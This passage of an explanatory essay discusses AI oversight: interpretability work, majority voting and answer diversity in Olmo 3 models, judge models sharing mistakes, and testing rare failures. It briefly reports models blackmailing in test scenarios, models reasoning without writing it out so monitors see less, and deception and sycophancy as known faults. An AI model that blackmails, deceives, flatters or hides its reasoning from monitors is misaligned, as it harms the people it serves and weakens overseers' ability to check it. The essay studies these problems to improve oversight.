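Lindsey (2026), who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, is more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written in December, Lindsey says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, which came from older, mostly smaller models and included both failures and successes. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone after training on scenarios like the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far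 more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

Lindsey also expects a model's outputs to become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team is therefore working on methods that inspect a model's internal activations.

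A fault in a model's everyday answers is a good reason to look for the same fault in serious cases, but good everyday answers are only weak evidence that the model is safe in serious cases.

### Asking the same question again

People can check a model by asking it the same question several times. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong or the question is open. Researchers also use *majority voting*, which takes the most common of many answers.

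Voting helps when a model's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose a model gives the right answer to every question 60% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time. A vote over 16 attempts, with ties broken at random, is right 79% of the time. A second model always answers 60% of the questions correctly and, on each of the others, repeats the same wrong answer on every attempt. It is just as accurate on a single attempt, but voting doesn't improve its accuracy, and its answers to a question agree whether they are right or wrong.

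Karouzos and colleagues found a large difference of this kind in the Olmo 3 models. On the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K, voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and the final Think model's by only 0.4. They attribute the small gain to the Think model's correct answers being nearly identical.

The Think model had little left to gain from voting because it was already right 93% of the time on a single attempt. The base model was right 56% of the time on a single attempt and about 80% with voting, so anyone who just wants the right answer is more likely to get it by asking the Think model once.

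The room for improvement was smaller still because voting can't choose an answer that never appears. Each model gave a correct answer at least once in 16 attempts on 94 to 97% of the problems, so voting could have added at most 1 to 4 points for the Think model and 38 to 41 for the base model. The base model gained 24 points, about 60% of what was possible, and the Think model gained 0.4 points, between 10 and 40% of what was possible. The base model still benefited more by this measure, but the difference is much smaller than the gains in points suggest.

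A comparison of two equally accurate models is more convincing. One was the Think model with its written reasoning suppressed, and the other had learned maths by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Both answered algebra problems correctly about 49% of the time. Voting raised the first model's accuracy by 7 points and the second's by 15, and the second model's correct answers were twice as varied. Suppressing a model's reasoning is unusual, though, so this pair may not be typical.

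Variety also helps when a program can pick out the right answer. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the Instruct model solved fewer problems than the Think model on the first attempt (81.2% against 87.7%) but more within 16 attempts (98.2% against 95.7%).

On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate, including the base model. Voting fails when a model's most common answer is wrong. If a model repeats a misconception 60% of the time and gives the right answer 40% of the time, a vote over 16 attempts is right only 21% of the time. The loss of diversity may amplify such errors, as Karouzos and colleagues say, but tuning can't be the whole cause if voting also harms the base model.

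These results don't isolate the effect of preference tuning, since most of the Think model's narrowing came from SFT. But which stage was responsible hardly matters for oversight. A confident mistake that the model repeats on every attempt is hard to notice, and harder if the model has also stopped using words such as "probably".

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Asking a different model avoids the problem only if that model makes different mistakes. Developers increasingly use language models to grade answers and to supply the judgments for preference tuning, so tuning can reward a mistake that the judge shares.

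Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models share mistakes. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option if each picks according to its own probabilities. Chance agreement is what two models of the same accuracy would reach if their mistakes were unrelated. For example, suppose two models are fully confident and each is right on 80% of questions with five options. By chance, both would be right 64% of the time and both would choose the same wrong option 1% of the time, so they would agree 65% of the time. If they actually agree on 86% of the questions, CAPA is (0.86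 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or 0.6.

The researchers then had nine models judge 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions. The judges marked each answer right or wrong without an answer key. The researchers measured the models' similarity and accuracy on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity.

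Much of this correlation could reflect accuracy, because better models are also more similar to good judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and remained statistically significant for every judge. In one case, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 marked 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family as correct, compared with 67% for a larger Llama model, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). The control for accuracy isn't perfect, since a model can do better on free-text questions than its multiple-choice score suggests.

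Shared mistakes also limit the benefit of using several judges. If three judges each miss one bad answer in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only one in a thousand. If they all make the same mistakes, together they still miss one in ten.

Goel and colleagues found that this problem may grow as models improve. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Mistakes overlapped more among the more accurate models, even after adjusting for the overlap expected by chance at their accuracy. The trend was stronger in instruction-tuned models, and the difficulty of the questions didn't seem to explain it. Tuning may therefore contribute, but the comparison doesn't isolate preference tuning. The study used multiple-choice questions and models available by early 2025, so it doesn't show how much judges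 share preferences about emails or stories.

Differences between models can also help in training. In another experiment, small models that had been trained on a task labeled examples for larger models, which raised the larger models' average accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%. The gain tended to be greater when the two models shared fewer mistakes, even after accounting for the gap in their accuracy.

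Answers to open-ended requests are often hard to judge because people disagree about which is better. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers, and 25 preferences for each of 500 pairs. They compared these with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four models prompted to act as judges. The scores matched the average human rating less well when people disagreed or when the answers were of similar quality.

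Some of that drop would occur even if the judge were equally good on all answers. When answers have nearly the same average rating, small scoring errors are enough to change their order. Averages are also less precise where raters disagree, and the sets of most disputed answers contained only about 15 to 120 answers each. The result still matters because a reward model has to score those answers, and a similar model acting as judge may make the same errors.

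### Why narrower behavior can be easier to test

Predictability can also help oversight. If a model nearly always answers a request the same way, ten samples are enough to show what most users will see. After SFT, the short answers in Samanta and colleagues' study also depended much less on how the request began, so testing one wording may cover many others. Testers would need more samples and wordings to learn as much about a base model.

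This advantage applies only to typical answers. If a model gives a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts, 100 samples will miss it about 90% of the time. If tuning reduces the rate to once in a million, almost any test will miss it, but about a thousand people would still receive it if a billion people each sent the request once. The reduction is a large improvement for users, but it makes the remaining failures harder to study.

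Once developers can measure a fault, they can often reduce it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten known faults, such as deception. The best methods significantly reduced the faults and largely preserved the models' general ability. The improvements carried over to a benchmark that the agents hadn't trained against, to audits in longer conversations and to larger models. The agents' best methods also outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. These results are encouraging evidence that fixes can generalize, but they cover only faults that someone has already defined and built a test for. Developers may lack a test even for a fault they know about, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it had no launch test for sycophancy.

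Changes in style are among the easiest to measure. A developer could send a few hundred everyday requests to the old and new versions of a model, sample several answers to each, and have a program count lists, disclaimers, compliments and uncertain words. People could then read the answers that had changed most. Because the comparison doesn't rely on users' approval, it could flag a flattering model that users like. It would need to cover more than the feature the developer had just corrected, because a correction can have side effects, as Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty did.
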